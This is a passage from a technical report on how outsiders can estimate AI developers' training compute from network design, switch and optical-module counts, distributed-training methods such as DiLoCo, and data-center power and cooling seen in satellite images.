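| Matrix arithmetic per GPU | 83% | 100% |
| Power per server | 2,500 W | 4,200 W |
| Switches | 122 | 1,320 |
| Cost of network | 350 | 4,000 |
| Cost of servers | 11,250 | 19,000 |
| Total cost | 11,600 | 23,000 |

The network accounts for about a third of the saving. The whole cluster, including storage and switches, used just over 3 MW.

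DeepSeek paid for this with software work. On its servers, data could move between a GPU and the network card at only about 9 GB/s, and all-reduces with Nvidia's NCCL library reached between 1.6 and 4.8 GB/s. The engineers therefore wrote their own library, HFReduce, which works as follows:

1. Each GPU copies its gradients into the server's main memory.
2. The CPU adds the eight lists of gradients together.
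3. The network card exchanges only this sum with other servers, using RDMA.
4. The CPU returns the final total to the GPUs.

HFReduce is designed to use the CPU and main memory, which GPUDirect RDMA bypasses, and it reached 6.3 to 8.1 GB/s. The absence of GPUDirect RDMA is therefore not strong evidence against training.

The design suited the models of 2021, when DeepSeek built the cluster and most popular models had fewer than a billion parameters. Language models strained it, so DeepSeek added NVLink bridges between pairs of GPUs to allow tensor parallelism. With the bridges, going from 64 to 512 GPUs cut the time per step for a 13-billion-parameter model from 64.1 to 9.7 seconds. That is 6.6 times faster on eight times as many GPUs, or 82% of the ideal speedup, although An and colleagues give the figure as 91%. For a mixture-of-experts model, going from 40 to 640 GPUs achieved 76% of the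 ideal speedup.

The designers planned to return to one network card per GPU in their next cluster to handle mixture-of-experts training. They had been able to save money on the network only while their models were small enough.

A search for InfiniBand would have found this cluster, but a search for NVLink would have missed it in its early years. An analyst who found the 122 switches and assumed the DGX ratio of switches to GPUs would have estimated about 920 GPUs, less than a tenth of the true number.

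### Many local steps, then one exchange

DeepSeek's servers still exchanged gradients at every step. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, reduced how often distant groups of chips have to communicate at all. Their algorithm, whose name stands for "distributed low-communication", has two optimizers, one inside each group and one for all of them together:

1. Every worker starts with the same parameters. A worker is a group of accelerators, possibly a whole data center, with a full copy of the model.
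2. Each worker trains its copy on its own share of the data for *H* steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each worker subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference records how far local training has moved the model, and in which direction.
4. The workers average their differences. This is the only time they communicate.
5. The second optimizer uses the average to update the old shared parameters. It has momentum, meaning that it also continues partly in the direction of earlier updates.
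6. Every worker replaces its copy with the result and begins the next round.

With *H* = 500, a run of 64,000 steps needs 128 exchanges instead of 64,000. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, each full copy sends about 280 GB per exchange. Over 500 steps, standard training would send

500 × 280 GB = 140,000 GB

and DiLoCo would send 280 GB. If each step takes 10 seconds, the average traffic falls from 224 Gbit/s to 0.45 Gbit/s, which an ordinary business internet connection can carry.

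The saving applies only to traffic between workers. A worker with a thousand accelerators still has to synchronise them at every step, so it needs a fast network inside its building.

DiLoCo is not mathematically equivalent to standard training, so it may produce a worse model. Douillard and colleagues used it to train a 150-million-parameter model with eight workers and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for standard training on the same amount of data. Waiting 1,000 steps between exchanges instead of 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. But their largest model had 400 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

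Later work suggests that the loss grows with the number of workers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites experiments in which going from one worker to eight reduced quality as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, 10,000 workers would need

1.5^(log₈ 10,000) ≈ 6

times as much computation as a single cluster. This is a long extrapolation from small numbers of workers, but the penalty is much smaller for a company that joins a few large sites than for a network of thousands of volunteers.

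Google DeepMind has tested the method at the company's end of that range. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. In this version, the workers don't all have to wait for one another. In a simulation of eight data centers, it required 0.84 Gbit/s of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gbit/s for standard data parallelism. In real training runs, the two methods produced models with nearly equal benchmark scores (64.1% and 64.4%). These are a developer's results for its own method, but a leading AI company has now trained a mid-sized model across distant regions without building special links.

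### The largest runs over the internet

Several smaller organisations have trained models on chips that communicate over the internet. The table shows the compute used in each run, estimated with a standard rule of six operations per parameter per token, and compares it with that of Grok 4, a frontier model that xAI released in 2025.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Hardware | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
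| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 groups of at least 8 B200s | 5 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 nodes over 40 days, mostly consumer GPUs | 3 × 10^22 |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 separate A100s | 7 × 10^20 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | xAI's own data center | About 5 × 10^26 |

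Covenant-72B used the most computation of the internet runs, about a thousandth of what Grok 4 used. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used a relative of DiLoCo with only 30 local steps between exchanges, and compressed each exchange. From every block of 4,096 numbers, a participant sent only the 64 largest, with 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This reduced each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a 146-fold reduction. The participant saved whatever it hadn't sent and added most of it to the next round. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023.

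Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange of updates took 70 seconds after 20 minutes of computation, over connections limited to 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads. These figures are hard to reconcile with the model's size. A compressed update is about 2 GB, which takes 143 seconds to upload at 110 Mbit/s. Downloading the updates of 19 other participants at 500 Mbit/s would take about ten minutes. The 70-second exchange would be possible if the limits applied separately to each of a participant's eight GPUs, but then each participant would have needed a connection of several gigabits per second.

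Every participant in Covenant-72B needed a server that could hold the whole model. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) instead used pipeline parallelism, which splits the model into stages on different machines, so home computers could take part. They compressed the activations sent between stages about a hundredfold. During their Pluralis-8B run, nodes left 607 times and joined 669 times. The run processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as an H100 cluster would have.

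Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a run with more parameters than any of the others. It showed that 48 single GPUs in five data centers could train one very large model together at about 65% of the speed of chips located together. Macrocosmos, the company behind the run, stopped it after about two days to save money. The model was not well trained, having seen only about a thousandth as much data as Covenant-72B.

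In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in training runs over the internet was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted that this would happen, mainly because it saw the supply of chips as a harder limit than bandwidth. At its peak speed, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins and the largest of its kind, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, which is 25 times fewer than were used to train Grok 4.

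### Joined campuses

Large companies can lay their own fibre between data centers instead of relying on the internet. With enough fibre, they can synchronise at every step and avoid DiLoCo's loss of quality. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through a design for a 10 GW training run, which is more power than any single site in the United States could easily supply.

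| Quantity | Epoch AI's assumption |
|---|---|
| Sites | 23, near gas power plants with 300 to 800 MW to spare |
| Network | A fibre ring of 4,800 km |
| Chips | About 3.7 million Blackwell GPUs at 30% utilisation |
| Model | 72 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 4 trillion |
| Data | 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days |
| Batch | 1.1 billion tokens |
| Link between neighbouring sites | 6 million Gbit/s in each direction |

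Dividing the data by the batch size gives about 1.8 million updates, so the sites have 4.8 seconds for each. Epoch AI allows 5% of that, about 0.25 seconds, for the exchange of gradients. In a ring that carries data both ways, each link has to carry one full set of gradients in each direction. At 16 bits per parameter, that takes

72 × 10^12 × 16 ÷ (6 × 10^15) ≈ 0.19 seconds

Light takes another 0.024 seconds to travel 4,800 km through fibre, so the exchange takes about 0.22 seconds in total. That would add at most five days to the run, even if none of the exchange overlapped with computation.

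Each link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and its installation would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million. The total of $410 million is small compared with about $90 billion for the buildings and about $150 billion for the racks of chips.

The batch size is the assumption most likely to be wrong. Epoch AI extrapolates it from smaller experiments, and it is about 17 times the largest batch that DeepSeek used for V3. If training worked well only with batches a quarter as large, the sites would have 1.2 seconds per update, and the same exchange would lengthen training by up to 18%. The company could compensate by adding fibre, overlapping more of the communication with computation, or using a method like DiLoCo. An error in the cost estimate would matter less, since even at ten times the estimate the network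 would account for less than 2% of the total cost.

According to Epoch AI, Google has already trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 km apart, and Microsoft plans to connect its large AI sites for joint training. But Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough power, because a distributed run has more points of failure and needs permits in many places.

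### How much a missing network is still worth

The RTX PRO 5500 clusters and DeepSeek's A100s make the absence of NVLink weaker evidence against training. The absence of a network between servers is still almost as strong a sign as before, because DeepSeek had such a network and the Chinese companies that tested desktop cards almost certainly did too.

Covenant-72B is the harder case because its participants could have used single eight-GPU servers with only an internet connection, and a warehouse full of such servers could train a model the same way without a fast network between them. The earlier example of a necessary sign assumed that 1% of training sites and 40% of other sites lack a fast scale-out network. If methods like Covenant-72B's raised the share for training sites to 5% (also an invented figure), the likelihood ratio would be 1 to 8, and finding no such network in a thorough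 search would lower a forecaster's probability of training from 20% to 3%, rather than to below 1%. There is less reason to adjust the figure for frontier training, because nobody is known to have trained a frontier model this way.

Joining campuses hardly affects this inference, because each campus has its own fast network, but it does affect the estimate of how large a model the owner can train. In Epoch AI's design, an analyst who treats one site's capacity as the limit for a single run could be wrong by a factor of 23. To correct for this, the analyst would have to look for links between the sites. The owner would need about 120 pairs of fibres on every stretch of the ring, construction permits, and hundreds of switches at each end. The US test for "linked data centers" requires similar evidence.

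Low-communication training produces much less detectable traffic between sites. A participant in Covenant-72B would upload about 2 GB and download up to 37 GB roughly every 21 minutes. An internet provider might notice the regular timing, but the average rate is only about 0.25 Gbit/s, which encrypted backups or video could also produce. Open projects also publish their progress, as Covenant-72B did through a public blockchain, but a developer trying to hide its training would not.

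The chips are harder to conceal. Covenant-72B's batch sizes and timings imply that each B200 performed at most 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days would take about 23,000 B200s, not counting any needed to make up for the quality lost by spreading the work so widely. At full load the chips alone would draw 23 MW, but across 2,900 locations that is only 8 kW each, too little to stand out in a satellite image or an electricity bill. The developer would still have to buy or rent 23,000 restricted chips, and their sellers would have records.

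## Estimating the number of chips from network equipment

Most developers put their chips in one cluster and buy switches to connect them. An outsider who learns how many switches a company bought can often estimate how many accelerators it has. The method relies on a layout called a fat tree, which most large clusters use in some form and which fixes the ratio of switches to endpoints. An endpoint is anything that plugs into the network, usually one accelerator's network card.

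### How a fat tree grows

A switch passes data between its ports, so one switch with 64 ports can connect 64 endpoints. A larger network needs several switches, and some of their ports must carry traffic between switches. *A Scalable, Commodity Data Center Network Architecture* (Al-Fares, Loukissas and Vahdat, 2008) showed how to connect tens of thousands of machines with many identical, cheap switches, so that every machine could communicate at its full speed. The design was adapted from one that Charles Clos had made for telephone exchanges half a century earlier.

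With switches of *k* ports, a two-level network works like this:

1. Each switch at the bottom, called a leaf, gives half its ports to endpoints and half to links going up. It serves *k*/2 endpoints and has as much bandwidth above it as below.
2. Each of a leaf's *k*/2 upward links goes to a different switch at the top, called a spine, so the network has *k*/2 spines.
3. Each spine has one port for each leaf, so the network can have at most *k* leaves.

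The full network therefore has

endpoints = *k* × *k*/2 = *k*²/2

switches = *k* + *k*/2 = 3*k*/2

To add a third level, the designer gives the spines upward links too. A group of *k*/2 leaves and *k*/2 spines, called a pod, then serves *k*²/4 endpoints and has the same number of links going up. Those links lead to *k*²/4 core switches, each with one port for every pod, so there can be *k* pods:

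endpoints = *k* × *k*²/4 = *k*³/4

switches = *k* × *k* + *k*²/4 = 5*k*²/4

| Ports per switch | Example | Two levels, at most | Three levels, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | The 2008 paper's design | 1,152 endpoints, 72 switches | 27,648 endpoints, 2,880 switches |
| 64 | Nvidia's 400 Gbit/s InfiniBand | 2,048 endpoints, 96 switches | 65,536 endpoints, 5,120 switches |
| 128 | Recent 400 Gbit/s Ethernet | 8,192 endpoints, 192 switches | 524,288 endpoints, 20,480 switches |

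Counting ports gives the same result faster. In a two-level network, each endpoint takes up three switch ports, one for its own link and two for a link between leaf and spine. A third level adds another link, which takes up two more ports. A network of 64-port switches therefore supports 64 ÷ 3 = 21.3 endpoints per switch with two levels and 64 ÷ 5 = 12.8 with three. These ratios also hold for networks below the maximum size, as long as the designer leaves few ports empty.

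### What 960 switches could mean

Suppose an analyst learns that a company has ordered 960 switches with 64 ports each. A two-level network can use only 96 of them, so a single network of this size needs three levels:

960 × 12.8 = 12,288

That is about 12,300 GPUs if each has one port. The network would have 384 leaves, 384 spines and 192 core switches.

But the company may be building several networks instead of one. Ten separate two-level networks would also use exactly 960 switches and would connect 20,480 GPUs. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball 2024), a study by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that one major company trains across several InfiniBand networks by joining them through its ordinary Ethernet, so the analyst can't rule out separate networks on the grounds that they are useless for training.

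Many designs fall between these two cases because the owner saves money on the top level. Engineers call a network oversubscribed if the endpoints can together send more data than its upper levels can carry. At 5:1, as Al-Fares and colleagues explain, some patterns of traffic get only 20% of the machines' full bandwidth. If a three-level network is oversubscribed *r*:1 at the top, each endpoint takes up

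3 + 2/*r*

switch ports. With *r* = 1 this gives the five ports of a full fat tree, and as *r* grows it approaches the three ports of separate networks. At 7:1, the 960 switches would connect about 18,700 GPUs. Patel and Nishball write that nobody builds a full fat tree for the largest GPU clusters, because every extra level needs more switches and more optical equipment.

Other details of the purchase can move the estimate further:

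| What the analyst learns about the 960 switches | GPUs |
|---|---|
| One full three-level network, one port per GPU | 12,288 |
| The top level is oversubscribed 7:1 | 18,700 |
| They form ten separate networks | 20,480 |
| Each GPU has two ports | 6,144 |
| A quarter of the switches serve storage | 9,216 |
| 5% of the switches are spares | 11,700 |
| Each switch has 128 ports | 24,576 |

The number of network ports per GPU depends on the cluster's design. Cisco's guide for racks of Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell Ultra system, gives the option of using one or both of the 400 Gbit/s ports on each GPU's network card. Using both creates two parallel networks, each with 72 ports per rack. In DeepSeek's A100 cluster, eight GPUs shared one network card. With that design, 12,288 ports would be enough for 98,304 GPUs.

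The 5% for spares is an invented figure, but owners of large clusters do keep spare parts on site. They also keep spare servers switched on, ready to replace any that fail. Those servers take up ports and contain working GPUs, so an estimate based on the switch count includes chips that aren't contributing to the training run.

The number of ports per switch matters even more for very large clusters, because it can change the number of levels the network needs. With 64-port switches, a full network of 98,304 GPUs needs a fourth level and uses seven switch ports per GPU, which requires 10,752 switches. With 128-port switches, the same network needs only three levels and 3,840 switches. The model number on an invoice is therefore nearly as important as the quantity for estimating the number of GPUs.

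Several of these corrections can apply at once. If a quarter of the 960 switches serve storage and each GPU has two ports, the estimate falls to 4,608 GPUs. So even excluding designs as unusual as DeepSeek's, the number of switches alone is consistent with anywhere from about 4,600 to 24,600 GPUs.

### Nvidia's recommended designs

The simplest check is on clusters for which the vendor publishes a parts list. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* gives these switch counts for H100 clusters on InfiniBand:

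| GPUs | Leaf | Spine | Core | GPUs per switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 32 | 16 | None | 21.3 |
| 2,048 | 64 | 32 | None | 21.3 |
| 4,096 | 128 | 128 | 64 | 12.8 |
| 8,192 | 256 | 256 | 128 | 12.8 |
| 16,384 | 512 | 512 | 256 | 12.8 |

The formula fits every row of the table exactly. This is a weak test, since Nvidia's engineers presumably used the same arithmetic, but it means the method should work well for buyers who follow Nvidia's recommendations. Doubling the cluster from 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs adds the third level and more than triples the number of switches, from 96 to 320.

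A full parts list is closer to what an outsider might find on an invoice. NVIDIA's *Major Components* describes a cluster with 127 servers, or 1,016 H100s, and 64 InfiniBand switches of the same model. Of these switches, 48 are for communication between GPUs and 16 are for storage. An analyst who assumed that all 64 connected GPUs would estimate 64 × 21.3 ≈ 1,365 GPUs, about a third too many.

GPUs can also be counted from the optical modules on the same list, which are small devices that plug into a port and turn electrical signals into light. Every optical link needs a module port at each end, so each GPU accounts for four module ports in a two-level network and six in a three-level one. Nvidia lists 1,536 modules in the switches and 508 in the servers. Each module serves two ports, so this is about two modules per GPU rather than four. The server modules are the most useful item on the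 list, because 508 modules with two ports each give exactly 1,016, the number of GPUs.

When the network's design is unknown, the number of optical modules is a less reliable guide to the number of GPUs than the number of switches. Some servers use modules with only one port, and owners can use copper cables for short links, which need no optical modules. An order of 36,864 modules for a full three-level network could mean 6,144 GPUs if every module has one port, 12,288 if every module has two, or 18,432 if every module has two and copper connects the GPUs to the leaf switches.

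Switches are also weak evidence of which chips they connect. The B200 edition of NVIDIA's *Major Components* lists the same storage switch model as the H100 edition. A B200 has more than twice the peak 8-bit performance of an H100, so 12,288 GPUs could be about 12,300 H100e if they are H100s or about 28,000 if they are B200s.

### Meta's two clusters

Meta is a harder case because it designs much of its own equipment. Meta (2024) announced two Llama 3 clusters, one using InfiniBand and the other RoCE, each with 24,576 H100s and 400 Gbit/s links.

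The InfiniBand cluster has Nvidia's Quantum-2 switches, which have 64 ports. In a later post, Meta (2024) explains that it optimised this cluster for full bisection bandwidth, which means that one half of the GPUs can send to the other half at full speed. A full fat tree would need

24,576 ÷ 12.8 = 1,920 switches

The announcement gives the switch model but not the number of switches, so somebody could check this prediction, but it does not yet show that the method works.

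More is known about the RoCE design. *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao et al., 2024) describes its three levels. A switch in each rack connects the GPUs there, cluster switches join the racks into a zone, and aggregator switches join the zones within a building. Meta deliberately oversubscribed the links between zones, and its scheduling software places each job so that little traffic crosses them. All-reduces tolerate the oversubscription well, but all-to-all exchanges, in which every GPU sends data to every other, need full bandwidth. *Meta's H100 clusters*, a set of technical notes on the 24,576-GPU machines, gives the oversubscription ratio between zones as 7:1 and the number of racks as 1,536, each with two eight-GPU servers.

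The Next Platform counted the switches in a slightly larger version of the design, with 32,256 GPUs, from slides that Meta presented in 2023. It found 2,016 rack switches, 144 cluster switches and 18 aggregation switches, for a total of 2,178. The standard formula for 64-port switches gives

2,178 × 12.8 ≈ 27,900

which is 14% too low. That looks respectable, but it is mostly luck. Each of Meta's rack switches serves 16 GPUs instead of 32, so the design has more leaves than the formula assumes. Its cluster switches are large modular machines, each with the equivalent of at least 224 ports facing the racks, so it has far fewer switches above them. The two errors nearly cancel. If the analyst then corrected for the 7:1 oversubscription, which is a real feature of the design, the estimate would rise to about 42,400 and be almost a third too high.

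Counting only the rack switches works much better:

2,016 × 16 = 32,256

This estimate requires knowing how many GPUs share a rack switch, but the analyst can work that out from the server model and by inspecting one rack. The estimate doesn't depend on how the upper levels of the network are built.

Even this count can be too high if it includes switches from another network. Meta's training racks also connect to a second network, which loads data and saves copies of the model, and Gangidi and colleagues describe separate rack switches for it. Both networks use Ethernet, so their switches could be confused. If an order for the 24,576-GPU cluster listed 3,072 rack switches, half for each network, someone who counted them all as training switches would estimate 49,152 GPUs, twice the actual number.

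Meta also bought more network capacity than its GPUs could use. To relieve congestion, its engineers doubled the bandwidth between the rack switches and the cluster switches, which Gangidi and colleagues call an expensive short-term fix. An outsider who saw only the equipment between those two levels could mistake the cluster for one twice as large. An analyst who counted optical modules would underestimate the cluster's size if they assumed that every link was optical, since Meta (2024) describes copper cables between the GPUs and the switch in their rack.

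These clusters are now small by Meta's standards. Meta (2025) reports that its RoCE clusters grew from 4,000 to 24,000 to 129,000 GPUs in less than two years, and Meta (2026) describes clusters of hundreds of thousands of GPUs across several data centers and regions. At that scale, the switches in one building no longer show how many chips can work on one job.

### Huawei's 384-chip system

Rack-scale systems also contain a different kind of switch, used for the scale-up network, which doesn't indicate how many racks the scale-out network joins. NVIDIA's design for GB200 racks lists NVLink separately from Ethernet and InfiniBand, so analysts can easily exclude it from the count. For Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, an estimate can be badly wrong if the analyst doesn't exclude the scale-up switches.

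*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper from Huawei, gives the layout. Twelve racks hold 48 nodes of eight accelerators each, and another four hold only switches. Every node contains seven switch chips, and the four switch racks contain another 112:

48 × 7 + 112 = 448

The system therefore has more switch chips than accelerators. All 448 switch chips belong to the scale-up network, which is separate from the RoCE network between systems and from a third network for storage and management.

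The CloudMatrix 384's optical modules are an even more misleading guide to its chip count. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) puts the number of modules at 6,912, each running at 400 Gbit/s, and attributes the vast majority to the scale-up network. Nvidia's parts list has two modules per GPU. At that ratio, an order for 6,912 modules would suggest about 3,400 accelerators, nine times the true number of 384.

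Huawei's paper doesn't give the number of modules in its description of the network, but it gives enough detail to test the figure. Each switch chip in a node has 16 links to the switch racks, which makes

48 × 7 × 16 = 5,376 links

At roughly 390 GB/s per accelerator, each link carries about 220 Gbit/s, so a 400 Gbit/s module can serve about two links. Each link has two ends, so the scale-up network needs about 5,376 modules, or 14 per accelerator, which is also the figure Patel and colleagues give. The remaining 1,536 modules, or four per accelerator, match what a two-level scale-out network would need if each accelerator had one 400 Gbit/s port and each module served one port. Huawei's paper doesn't confirm this layout, but the total is at least plausible.

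Sources also disagree about the modules' speed, and the calculation fits 400 Gbit/s better than 800 Gbit/s. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* repeats the figure of 6,912 but gives the speed as 800 Gbit/s. At that speed, each module could serve about four links, so the scale-up network would need only half as many modules.

For this system, counting racks is a better way to estimate the number of chips than counting switches or modules. Each compute rack holds 32 accelerators, and an analyst could recognise the pattern of four switch racks among twelve compute racks in a photograph of the hall.

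### Where the evidence comes from

Technical papers by a cluster's owner or maker are the best source for its design. Gangidi and colleagues' paper, presented at a major networking conference, explains which switches serve training and why Meta doubled some of the links. Such papers include only what the company chooses to publish, and they are much less reliable as a guide to what it has today. Meta's largest clusters, for example, grew more than fivefold soon after the 24,000-GPU machines.

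Vendors' design documents are reliable for ratios and model numbers, but they describe what a customer could buy. NVIDIA notes that its parts list has to be adapted to each design. The documents also contain mistakes. In the H100 edition of NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, the switch table assigns 56 building blocks of 32 servers to a cluster of 2,048 servers. The H200 edition gives the correct number, 64.

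Photographs and slides can show how many servers share a rack and how many switches sit above them. The Next Platform made a count of this kind, though from Meta's diagrams and not from pictures of the equipment. The outlet calls the diagrams imprecise and says it isn't clear how many ports the servers and switches have. It also describes the cluster as eight groups of 4,096 GPUs, which would make 32,768 instead of 32,256. Such images are good evidence of a cluster's layout, but one picture rarely shows the whole site, so they are fairly weak evidence of the total number of chips.

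Sales data can set an upper limit on a company's supply of chips. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory from Samsung before export bans, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips. This is consistent with Huawei's paper, which shows eight stacks on each chip. But they also estimate that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, supplied enough processor dies for only 1.05 million of these chips, plus 800,000 of an older model. An estimate based on memory alone would therefore be too high unless another factory supplied the remaining dies.

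They also argue that banned memory kept reaching China inside cheap packages from which buyers could remove it. Part of their evidence is that the revenue of CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's distributor in the region, rose sharply after the controls took effect. The timing fits, but revenue can also rise because of higher prices or other customers, and it doesn't show where any particular shipment went. Sales figures are therefore moderately good evidence of total supply but poor evidence about a single cluster.

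Customs records describe shipments that actually crossed a border, but a broad product category can mix 64-port InfiniBand switches with ordinary office equipment, and the importer may be a distributor. A public tender can be far more specific, with a model, a quantity and a delivery address, but it records what a buyer asked for, and the buyer may cancel or change the order. Job advertisements are the weakest evidence of the three. A company that wants engineers with InfiniBand experience probably has or plans an InfiniBand network, but its advertisement would read much the same for 1,000 GPUs as for 50,000.

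News and commentary provide less independent evidence than the number of publications suggests, because many can repeat the same estimate. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* gives Huawei's module count as 6,912 without citing a source. Patel and colleagues and Tom's Hardware give the same number, but Tom's Hardware credits SemiAnalysis, and Forrester's figure may well have the same origin. An analyst who treated the three publications as independent evidence would be far too confident. Forrester also writes that the design eliminates hierarchical hops, but Huawei's own paper describes two levels of switches.

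Errors can grow when a summary combines many sources. AMD's *Comparative Analysis of Scale-Out RoCE Network Traffic Patterns and Loads* lists Meta's network as oversubscribed 1:2, but Gangidi and colleagues use that ratio for the doubled links above the racks, which are undersubscribed. AMD also estimates that DeepSeek trained its V2 model on between 2,000 and 50,000 GPUs, a 25-fold range. By comparison, the estimate from the order for 960 switches had a range of about fivefold, even with their purpose unknown.

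## Estimating the number of chips from power, cooling and buildings

Outsiders rarely see a company's switch orders, but they can buy satellite pictures of its buildings. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the owner has to remove from the building. The cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the walls, where it is visible in satellite pictures. An analyst can estimate how much heat it removes, work back to the power the chips use, and divide by the power per chip to estimate the number of chips.

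Epoch AI's database of AI data centers relies mainly on this method. Its *Methodology* gives the formulas, so readers can trace an estimate from the picture to the final number and see where it might be wrong.

### Finding the site

The search for a data center usually starts with company announcements, news reports or other databases, which may name only a county. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers looked for freshly cleared land in satellite pictures of the county. They found large buildings whose design they recognised from an Amazon site in Indiana. They also found Amazon and Microsoft data centers by accident while looking for one of Meta's in a business park in New Albany, Ohio.

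A large building with a flat roof could also be a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI looks for three things that together indicate a modern AI data center:

- Cooling units, which are rectangular boxes with fans on top.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, which stand in rows beside the building.
- A substation, which in the United States is usually an open grey lot with transformers and cables. In China it is often inside a building of its own.

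The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how to tell generators, cooling towers and air-cooled chillers apart. Generators have no fans on top. Cooling towers have a few very large fans, while air-cooled chillers have many small ones, which show up clearly only in pictures sharper than 30 centimetres per pixel. Free pictures from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, at 10 metres per pixel, are sharp enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were finished. Pictures taken before the roof goes on may show how many rows of racks the owner has planned.

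Construction permits are the other main source. Backup generators pollute the air, so American data centers normally need an air quality permit. The application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Owners often buy enough generators to run the whole site, but the largest AI data centers increasingly have far fewer.

### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. The next step is

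IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling units also have to remove. To get the power of the whole site, Epoch AI uses

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

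Google's data center in Omaha provides a good test of the cooling model. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, from which the model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gives the towers' total water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By an industry convention, every 3 gallons per minute corresponds to 4,396 W of heat, so

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

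The two results differ by less than 1%. But the permit confirms only how much heat the towers can remove, which is somewhere between IT power and total facility power. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the building could therefore have about 175 to 210 MW of IT power. Satellites also can't measure fan speed, so the estimate is the most power the building could use, not what it uses on a given day.

Analysts who start from a published power figure need to know what it measures. Epoch AI puts total facility power at 20% to 50% above IT power, and average consumption at 60% to 80% of capacity. Using the middle of these ranges, "100 MW" means about 74 MW of IT power if it is the capacity of the whole facility, and about 106 MW if it is the average on an electricity bill.

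### From megawatts to chips

Sometimes a company publishes the number and type of its chips. Epoch AI then calculates the power from the chips and uses the result to check the cooling model:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14, the IT overhead, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers.

More often, Epoch AI has to infer the chip type from the owner and the date. It estimates which chips each company has bought and assumes that they go into service a quarter of a year after the sale. For a Google site that was operating in early 2026, it would assume a mix of TPUv6e and TPUv7 chips, and for a Microsoft site that was operating by mid-2025, Nvidia B200s. The number of chips is then

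chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the CPUs, memory and network cards that share a server with the accelerators. For Nvidia's GB200 racks, the two overheads multiply to 1.74, and Epoch AI uses the same figure for other makers' servers. The last step converts chips into H100e:

H100e = chips × 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

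Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power and its owner uses GB200 racks. The GPUs in these racks draw about 1,200 W each, somewhat more than the 1,000 W B200 module, so

100,000,000 ÷ (1,200 × 1.74) ≈ 48,000 chips

Each performs about 5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, as many as 2.5 H100s, so the site has about 120,000 H100e.

The site could instead have Huawei chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the database entry for a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, estimates 81,000 H100e on 170 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, on another site in the region, estimates 123,000 H100e on 221 MW. At those ratios, 100 MW would support 48,000 or 56,000 H100e, so roughly 50,000.

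The Huawei site would have less computing capacity but more chips. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a press account of a longer Epoch AI analysis, reports about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs at Horinger. These chips use about 1,500 W of IT power each, compared with 2,088 W for a GPU in a GB200 rack, so 100 MW is enough for about 66,000 of them. On average, each is equivalent to 0.72 H100s.

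| What the 100 MW powers | H100e |
|---|---|
| GB200-class chips | 120,000 |
| Huawei chips, as at Horinger | 48,000 |
| Huawei chips, as at Ulanqab | 56,000 |
| Google's current mix at Omaha | 84,000 |
| Google's expected mix at Omaha in 2028 | 229,000 |

An analyst who measured a building's power perfectly but assumed it held Nvidia chips when it held Huawei chips would overestimate its computing capacity by a factor of more than two.

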